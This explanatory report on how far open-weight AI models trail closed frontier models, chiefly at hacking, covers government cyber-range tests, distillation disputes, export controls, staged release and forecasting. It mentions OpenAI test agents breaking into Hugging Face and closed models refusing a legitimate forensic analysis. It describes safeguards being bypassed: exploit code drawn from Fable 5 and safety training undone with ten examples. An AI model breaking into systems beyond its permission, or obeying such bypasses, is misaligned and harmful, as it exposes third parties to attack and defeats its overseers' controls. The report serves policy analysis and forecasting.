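AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. One copies a company network of about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text). GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that was not the best available at the time.

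AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders, so success on one doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker who doesn't need the best model may prefer a weaker one, since the savings would pay for many more attempts. AISI did not buy the open-weight models from their developers, though, so its real costs may have differed.

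The lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that AISI has published no model-by-model results for the earlier period, so outsiders can't check that the lag has shrunk. The newer range is based on two open-weight models, and AISI warns against using it to predict future lags. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large gains in hacking ability, and no open-weight model in the July tests had matched them.

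The lag may have lengthened again since then. An October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate hacking index. That model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two organisations use different tests, which alone could explain the increase.

GLM-5.3 could still cause harm despite trailing the frontier by half a year. Later that month Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

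### One model, six lags

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because several groups tested it within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. The assessment rated it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking.

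CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The overall score covers 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Because the method accounts for the difficulty of each task, it can score and compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

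The table gives GLM-5.2's lag according to each test, counted in months from the release of the closed model it matched. The top row is the developer's own claim, which CAISI quotes in its report.

| Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim, from standard coding benchmarks | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
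| American hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| American overall benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| British simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The lag more than triples from the top row to the bottom, though every row has the same model and release date. The two hacking results in the middle agree closely, which is reassuring because separate governments got them using different tasks. The table can support a claim that open-weight models trail by two months or by seven.

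### Why the tests disagree

Some benchmarks are now too easy to show a gap. On a set of difficult high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and the closed models in CAISI's comparison scored between 97 and 100. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. An index with many easy benchmarks will make open and closed models look closer than they are.

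Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks by training on similar questions, or train on the benchmark questions themselves by accident because they are all over the internet. CAISI checked for this with an unpublished software test it wrote, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repairs, they scored 75 and 81. The tests differ in other ways too, but CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6 on the unpublished one.

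A study posted on an online forum in 2026 compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The researchers set score thresholds, at every 5 percent of the range on most benchmarks, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since.

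Some of that difference may come from problems with the private tests. Their owners often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers had also seen parts of at least two of the "private" tests, which would make the open-weight models look further behind. Even so, tuning is probably the main reason, and Epoch AI lists it as a reason its own four-month figure may be too short. Forecasts about real work, where nobody publishes the questions in advance, should therefore lean towards the longer lags.

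The lag also seems to grow with task length. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the 32-step attack. A model that makes a few more mistakes per step can do almost as well on a short task and still fail a long one, just as small failure rates over hundreds of manufacturing steps can ruin a night-vision tube. Task length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test that only required reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

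Finally, closed developers keep some models to themselves, and outsiders can usually test only the released ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a measured lag of four months is really seven, though the extra three months don't add to the time available to prepare. Unreleased models can be very capable. According to Commey, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model as the main driver.

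### Downloading a model and running it at home

The lags described so far all end when a model's weights are released, which corresponds to legal access. Running the model also takes hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long frontier ability takes to reach a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

The card's memory, about 30 gigabytes, limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI set aside 2 gigabytes for the system and 6.6 for the model's working memory during a conversation, leaving about 21 for the weights. After heavy compression, each parameter takes up a little over half a byte, so the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters. Models that reason at length need more working memory, around 15 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

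Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the best models small enough for such a card and another through the best models of any kind, and measured how many months the first trailed the second. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of academic knowledge, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI summarized this as 6 to 12 months, but warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

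Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate by late October 2026, so the figure is over a year old. It also describes small models rather than the open-weight models that lead the rankings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times as many as the gaming card can handle. Compressed in the same way, its weights alone would take up about 1.5 terabytes and fill 48 of those cards, which would cost around $120,000. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 specialised AI chips.

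Most people will therefore pay a company to run Kimi K3 for them. That makes the model affordable soon after release, but the hosting company can see what its customers do and can cut them off. Customers can switch to another host, which isn't possible with a closed model. Someone who has only a few thousand dollars and wants a model that nobody else can watch or withdraw still has to wait for a small model to catch up. Genome sequencing has a similar gap between buying the service and owning the machine, although a sequencer costs far more than a gaming card.

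### Four dates for each model

Commey proposes recording four dates for every model, since a single release date can hide long waits. The table applies them to Kimi K3.

| Date to record | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Announcement | 16 July 2026 |
| Hosted access, when people can use the model through a service | 16 July 2026 |
| Weights, when people can download it | 27 July 2026 |
| Deployment, when a particular user has it working | depends on the user |

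Raschka's 95-day lag for Kimi K3 runs to the day its weights came out, and would be 84 days if measured to hosted access. That difference is small, but the time between a model's debut and the release of its weights varies a lot. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019, while Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day of the announcement. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for safety before releasing its weights because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

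Hosted access may also give the public less capability than CAISI measured in closed models. CAISI tested versions without some of the safeguards that developers add for the public, and those safeguards may block the same work. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks. The public may first gain that capability when the weights are released.

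The deployment date is the hardest to find because it differs between users and nobody announces it. It also depends on what the model is used for. A security team has to test a patch and install it everywhere before the model has protected anything, while an attacker may need only one unpatched machine. Commey notes that nobody has measured how long either side takes, and that the published lags between models can't substitute for those measurements.

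A weaker model can even be deployed before a stronger one. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its team first gave the attackers' commands to closed models through commercial services, but the models refused to analyse them because they looked like an attack. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, working through more than 17,000 recorded events.

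## What could lengthen or shorten the AI lag

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three to ten months in 2025 and 2026, but that lag could change. In the historical cases, cost, ease of copying, willing suppliers and law determined how fast military capabilities reached consumers. All four also affect AI, and some are now lengthening the lag while others shorten it.

### Falling training costs

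Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that classified ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what this does to the spread of AI with a simple formula:

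p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts the money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts the operations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance each year.

As AI development becomes more efficient, more organisations can afford any given level of performance (the access effect). The biggest spenders also get more for their money and reach new levels first (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead. The leaders lose their advantage only when extra performance stops being useful. For example, software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved it little since.

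The formula can also be used to estimate the lag. Pilz and colleagues report that the arithmetic AI chips do per dollar doubled about every two years, while better image-recognition methods halved the arithmetic needed every nine months. Together these halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every 6.5 months, since 1 / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5. The ImageNet prices give almost the same figure. A follower that has the same chips and methods as the leader but spends 1/k as much reaches the leader's level 6.5 × log₂(k) months later.

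| Follower's spending, as a share of the leader's | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| one half | 6.5 |
| one quarter | 13 |
| one tenth | 22 |
| one hundredth | 43 |

By this estimate, a follower three to ten months behind the leader spends between a third and three quarters as much. Developers rarely publish their budgets, but the Chinese companies behind most of the best open-weight models can't freely buy the best American chips, so they probably spend less than that. If so, something besides falling costs is shortening their lag. The estimate is rough, because its rate of improvement in training methods comes from image recognition up to 2022.

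As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, the basic model unrealistically assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that nobody uses a model trained by someone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers also publish less about their methods than they used to. Both changes lengthen the lag. Publishing weights shortens it, because the public immediately gets a trained model without paying to train it.

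### Whether cheap models catch up

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether the gap between costly and cheap models will eventually close. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so the computing behind the cheap model also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

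They find that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has a ceiling, such as a test score out of 100, both models end up near it and the gap closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing, which is extremely slow. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a stronger program, even though programs can keep getting stronger.

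The same skill can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing in training. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps, and another, trained with 90 times the computing, makes one on 1 percent. On single steps they score 98 and 99 percent, so they look about equal. But if one mistake ruins a task, the first model completes a 34-step task about half the time, while the second does so with a 69-step task. GLM-5.2's results on AISI's short and long hacking tasks fit this pattern.

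Cheap models should eventually reach a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, however far ahead the leading models are by then. But an attacker's chances against a defender who has the newest closed model depend on the remaining gap between their models, which may keep growing.

The paper is much less useful for forecasting next year's lag. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap widens before it narrows, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time. They also assume that frontier spending keeps growing, which requires revenue to keep up, and that at least some progress in chips and methods reaches everyone.

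### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model, the teacher, thousands of questions, keeps the best answers, and trains the weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts to guide further training. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

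In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for reasoning models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

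OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In September it accused Moonshot of something similar, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. That month the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named those three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

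China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The newspaper complained that the agencies had published no evidence.

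Chinese researchers have described using US models to produce training data for their own. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, Shanghai researchers described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to write training material. These papers show that the practice is common, but they don't show that it explains the catch-up.

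A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Only the developers could settle this, by training the same model with and without the copied answers, and they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic has an interest in the answer too, because it sells the model being copied.

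The number of exchanges is a poor substitute for such a test. Anthropic counted almost 90 times as many exchanges from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek produced one of the leading open-weight models and MiniMax's models have been less prominent. A few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected.

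Outsiders can't distill a model until they have access to it, so if developers kept their best models in-house for longer, distilled copies would come later too.

### Who publishes strong weights, and whether they might stop

Chinese companies, mainly Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Publishing free weights can be profitable because it wins users, attracts developers who build compatible products, and undercuts competitors who charge for something similar, as Commey explains. Meta acknowledged that it benefits commercially when many people build on its Llama models. Chinese policy also encourages open models at home and abroad.

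Models also lose commercial value quickly, which makes them cheaper to give away. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell to about 4 percent after a year, mostly because rivals had released newer models. The whole market was growing so fast that the typical model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, so a company does give up revenue by publishing an older model's weights. Still, these figures suggest that companies holding back weights for profit would do so for months rather than years.

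Companies may also hold weights back for safety, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, though those weights were out by October. A government could impose longer delays. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American startups have asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, so the startups evidently think it might.

If Chinese developers had published no weights, Amazon's Ergo would probably have been the best open-weight model in early December 2026. Ergo's lag at release was nearly three times that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and decisions at a handful of companies would have caused the whole difference. No similarly small group of sellers could have kept GPS receivers or cheap drones off the market.

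### Export controls on models and chips

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted a service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that under such an order, a company that uses the model may also have to block its foreign employees from using it, even in internal tools.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it ended the order. Anthropic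 also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models for testing and to warn them faster about ways around its safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, objected that the government had acted without due process. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order gave no protection against the technique that prompted it, because people could do the same thing with other models. It also did not directly slow open-weight models.

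Chip controls act earlier, on the training of future models. In 2009 the Commerce Department decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import. A rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that serve such companies on a large scale.

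The requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at 4,736, so the limit is about 2,500 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so any effect on new Chinese models will probably not show until well into 2027. If the rule halved a developer's effective training budget, the formula above implies that the developer's lag would grow by six or seven months.

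The United States has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case, according to Commey.

Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut chip controls, because a developer can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. Both can be true, and the net effect depends on how much computing distillation needs compared with training from scratch, which nobody outside the companies knows. Fogelson and colleagues expect chip controls to delay but not stop a rival's progress on measures with a ceiling.

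### Memory and the price of a home machine

The lag before people can run a good model on their own computers depends on memory, which was scarce in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. Hardware costs had been falling by about 30 percent a year, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If memory instead became 25 percent more expensive in one year, a fixed budget would buy only 56 percent as much of it as under the old trend, and the largest model that fits would shrink proportionally.

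Better small models shorten the lag. The smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have also made it much easier for people without technical training to run compressed models. A shortage therefore mainly delays private users who want to run a strong model on their own hardware. A criminal group with money can rent a machine and download the weights onto it.

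### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also lengthen the lag by giving a few users access first. From April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. In June it released a new model in two versions. Vetted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which has filters that block dangerous requests. Staged release makes distillation harder, because outsiders cannot collect the model's outputs to train their own.

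The head start helps only if the selected defenders finish their repairs before attackers get an equally good model. Commey gives the probability of this as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put the model to use, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative values have defenders taking about 5 months on average and attackers about 13. A two-month head start then succeeds 32 percent of the time, six months 60 percent and a year 70 percent. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even a year's head start would succeed only 11 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real rates, so the formula is most useful for showing that faster repairs can matter more than a longer wait.

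Staged release also favours whoever the developer and its government choose. When Mythos 5 returned in June, some American organisations regained access while Anthropic was still negotiating it for its foreign partners.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

People who want to restrict open weights argue that a mistaken release is permanent and that a model's safeguards are easy to remove. Gomes, who opposes restriction, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Pilz and colleagues worry most about fields where attack is easier than defence. A better biological model, for example, may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. Fogelson and colleagues note that general access to such capabilities may be unacceptable even if it comes late.

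Gomes's best reply is that restricting open weights closes only one of several routes. The 20-cent experiment worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own retraining service. If one country restricts open weights, users can turn to foreign providers or unmonitored machines. Between October 2024 and May 2025, smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Gomes's reply weakens the case for restriction but doesn't defeat it, because a company that runs a retraining service can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

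Opponents also point to who would lose access. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI needs, according to research Gomes cites. Everyone else depends on foreign services or downloadable weights, and the June order showed how quickly a foreign service can disappear. Commey argues that a state agency or rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through a middleman, but a small hospital can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction holds defenders back for longer.

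The best objection to Commey's argument is that amateurs have no other route to these capabilities and gain the most from a free download. Commey accepts this and accounts for amateurs in the analysis. In a simulation of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping a model closed was the best policy in 2.5 percent of cases when amateur misuse was lowest and 38 percent when it was highest. Releasing weights with safeguards was most often the best policy overall, at 44 percent of cases. These shares changed a lot with the range of assumptions, and they are not probabilities. The dispute depends heavily on how many people would do serious harm with a free model but can't do it now, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

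Gomes proposes building checks into chips so that authorities could verify how people run open models. That would take years, because chips already in use lack such checks. In the meantime, an American ban on publishing weights would do little to lengthen the public's lag, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. A ban on using Chinese weights would bind law-abiding companies much more than criminals. Restriction would probably need Beijing's agreement to work.

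### Where history fits badly

Private companies are the first to hold most AI capabilities and need to sell them, so hosted access arrives within weeks or months, and others then have a chance to distil the models. The historical lags of 16 to 42 years to affordable access are therefore a poor starting point for estimating when hosted access will arrive. They may still be relevant if governments start keeping some models for themselves, a possibility the June order briefly raised.

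New AI models also come out much faster than new generations of earlier technologies did. Night-vision tubes took a decade or so to go from one generation to the next, which left time to write rules for each. The November chip rule came ten months after the Commerce Department had relaxed a related one, and in that time the leading closed and open-weight models both changed several times. Because the frontier changes every few months, forecasters who ask when the public will get it need to name a fixed level of ability.

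Officials were able to tighten access to GPS and satellite pictures after people had started using them, but they can't do that with published weights. Weights also don't wear out as drones do, so a model from 2024 answers as well today as it did then. People switch to better models as they appear, but someone who needs only what the old model can do has no reason to give it up. Defenders can only make a public model less useful, mainly by fixing the flaws it can find.

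## Making and checking a forecast

How long defenders have to fix those flaws depends on when an equally good open-weight model appears. A forecaster can assign a probability to each possible date and later check those probabilities against what happened. Most of the work is writing a precise question, because forecasts on a vague question can't be scored.

### Writing a question that can be settled

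A good forecasting question names a capability, a test that measures it, a threshold score, a kind of access, a closing date and someone who will run the test. One example is "Will anyone publish, by 7 November 2026, the weights of a model that solves The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts in a test by AISI or CAISI?" The Last Ones is AISI's simulated company network with the 32-step attack. "When will open models catch up with Mythos?" is a bad question because two people could look at the same evidence in December and give opposite answers.

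The threshold of 3 in 10 matches the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it was the first model to finish the attack. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Even the name of a model can be ambiguous, because it can cover several versions. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved the network in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI found that people had been arguing about different versions without realising it. Some had seen results for an early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing had a much stronger one. A forecasting question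 that states the required score avoids this problem.

The question should also cover the case where nobody runs the test. Counting that as a "no" is simple, but it makes the forecast partly about whether anyone will run the test.

### From lags to probabilities

The forecast combines several possible futures, or scenarios:

P(open by t) = the sum over all scenarios s of P(s) × F_s(t)

Here t is the time since a leading developer first had the capability, P(s) is the probability that scenario s is true, and F_s(t) is the probability that the lag is at most t in that scenario. The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that companies keep publishing strong weights. The chance of an open copy within a year is 80 percent if they do and 10 percent if they stop. The forecast for one year is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

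Splitting the forecast this way makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people who give 30 and 60 percent may agree about how fast developers can catch up and disagree only about whether governments will let them publish.

F_s(t) needs a whole distribution of lags, because a single number like "six months" gives no probability for month five or month nine. One convenient curve is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / ln k)

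where m is the median lag and k is the spread. There is about a two-thirds chance that the lag falls between m/k and m × k. Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point, which any spreadsheet can work out. The curve suits lags because it never goes below zero and allows for a few very long waits.

The median should come from a reference class with the same kind of access as the question. For downloadable weights, that means using the lags of three to ten months measured in 2025 and 2026, not the 16 to 42 years of the historical cases. The spread should usually be wider than published ranges, because those often describe an average or only two or three models.

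The last steps are to state a range, such as the dates by which the probability reaches 10 and 90 percent, and to write down which events would change the forecast. Recording both beforehand makes it harder to explain away a surprise.

### Looking back: Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In July, AISI published its estimate that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking. Adding that lag to 7 April gives a window of 7 August to 7 November.

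AISI warned against using its estimate this way. It based the estimate on closed models released up to February and called it "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate the more recent jumps" by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The warning was reasonable, because a lag measured during steady progress may not hold after a sudden leap.

The forecast did rather well anyway, at least on one kind of task. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview at building exploits, or working attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), a difference small enough that chance could easily produce it. Anthropic had predicted that models comparable to Mythos Preview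 would spread, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they "have now arrived". The lag was about 4.7 months, counting to the end of August.

Anthropic is independent of Z.ai but competes with it, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free rival. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57 for Mythos Preview. Two government reports scored the older GLM-5.2 at 21 and 24 on that test, so the gap of about three points between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little.

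No outside test seems to have shown a match on long attacks by early December. The closest published result on The Last Ones is from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which finished the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

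Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind at hacking, but that doesn't settle the matter because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives a model from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, but counting back from October gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview came out.

The answer therefore depends on the threshold:

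| Threshold | First open-weight model to reach it | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce most of the bug analyses Anthropic had showcased | small models, about the same time | about 0 |
| Solve The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3 | 3.6 |
| Build exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | 4.7 |
| Solve The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts | none confirmed | 8 or more |

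The first row comes from two studies covered in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. They are a weak test of catching up because they used bugs that Anthropic had already found and chosen to showcase.

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster in July gave an 80 percent chance of a match by 7 November. If the question was about building exploits, the score is 0.04, which is very good. If it was about solving The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and an unconfirmed match counts as a "no", the score is 0.64, much worse than always answering 50 percent.

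That "no" may even be wrong. On 4 November, three days before the window closed, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better at hacking than Kimi K3. But Moonshot's published hacking score comes from its own private test, so we can't use it to answer a question about The Last Ones.

### Looking forward: Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had been reviewed. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps.

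*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. According to AISI, both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier networks.

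The result has limits because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). In a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not break into fully hardened ones. A forecast about Zero Energy therefore doesn't extend to well-defended targets such as banks.

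The question could be "By what date will anyone have published the weights of a model that a government institute reports solving Zero Energy in at least half of ten or more runs?" Runs on a corrected version of the network should also count, since AISI may fix the setup error. The lag is counted from 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but the older model already meets the threshold.

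The weights, medians and spreads below are the author's assumptions. Nobody has measured them, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Scenario | Weight | Median lag, m | Spread, k | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual catch-up | 45% | 7 months | 1.5 | 5 to 10 months |
| Slow catch-up | 30% | 12 months | 1.5 | 8 to 18 months |
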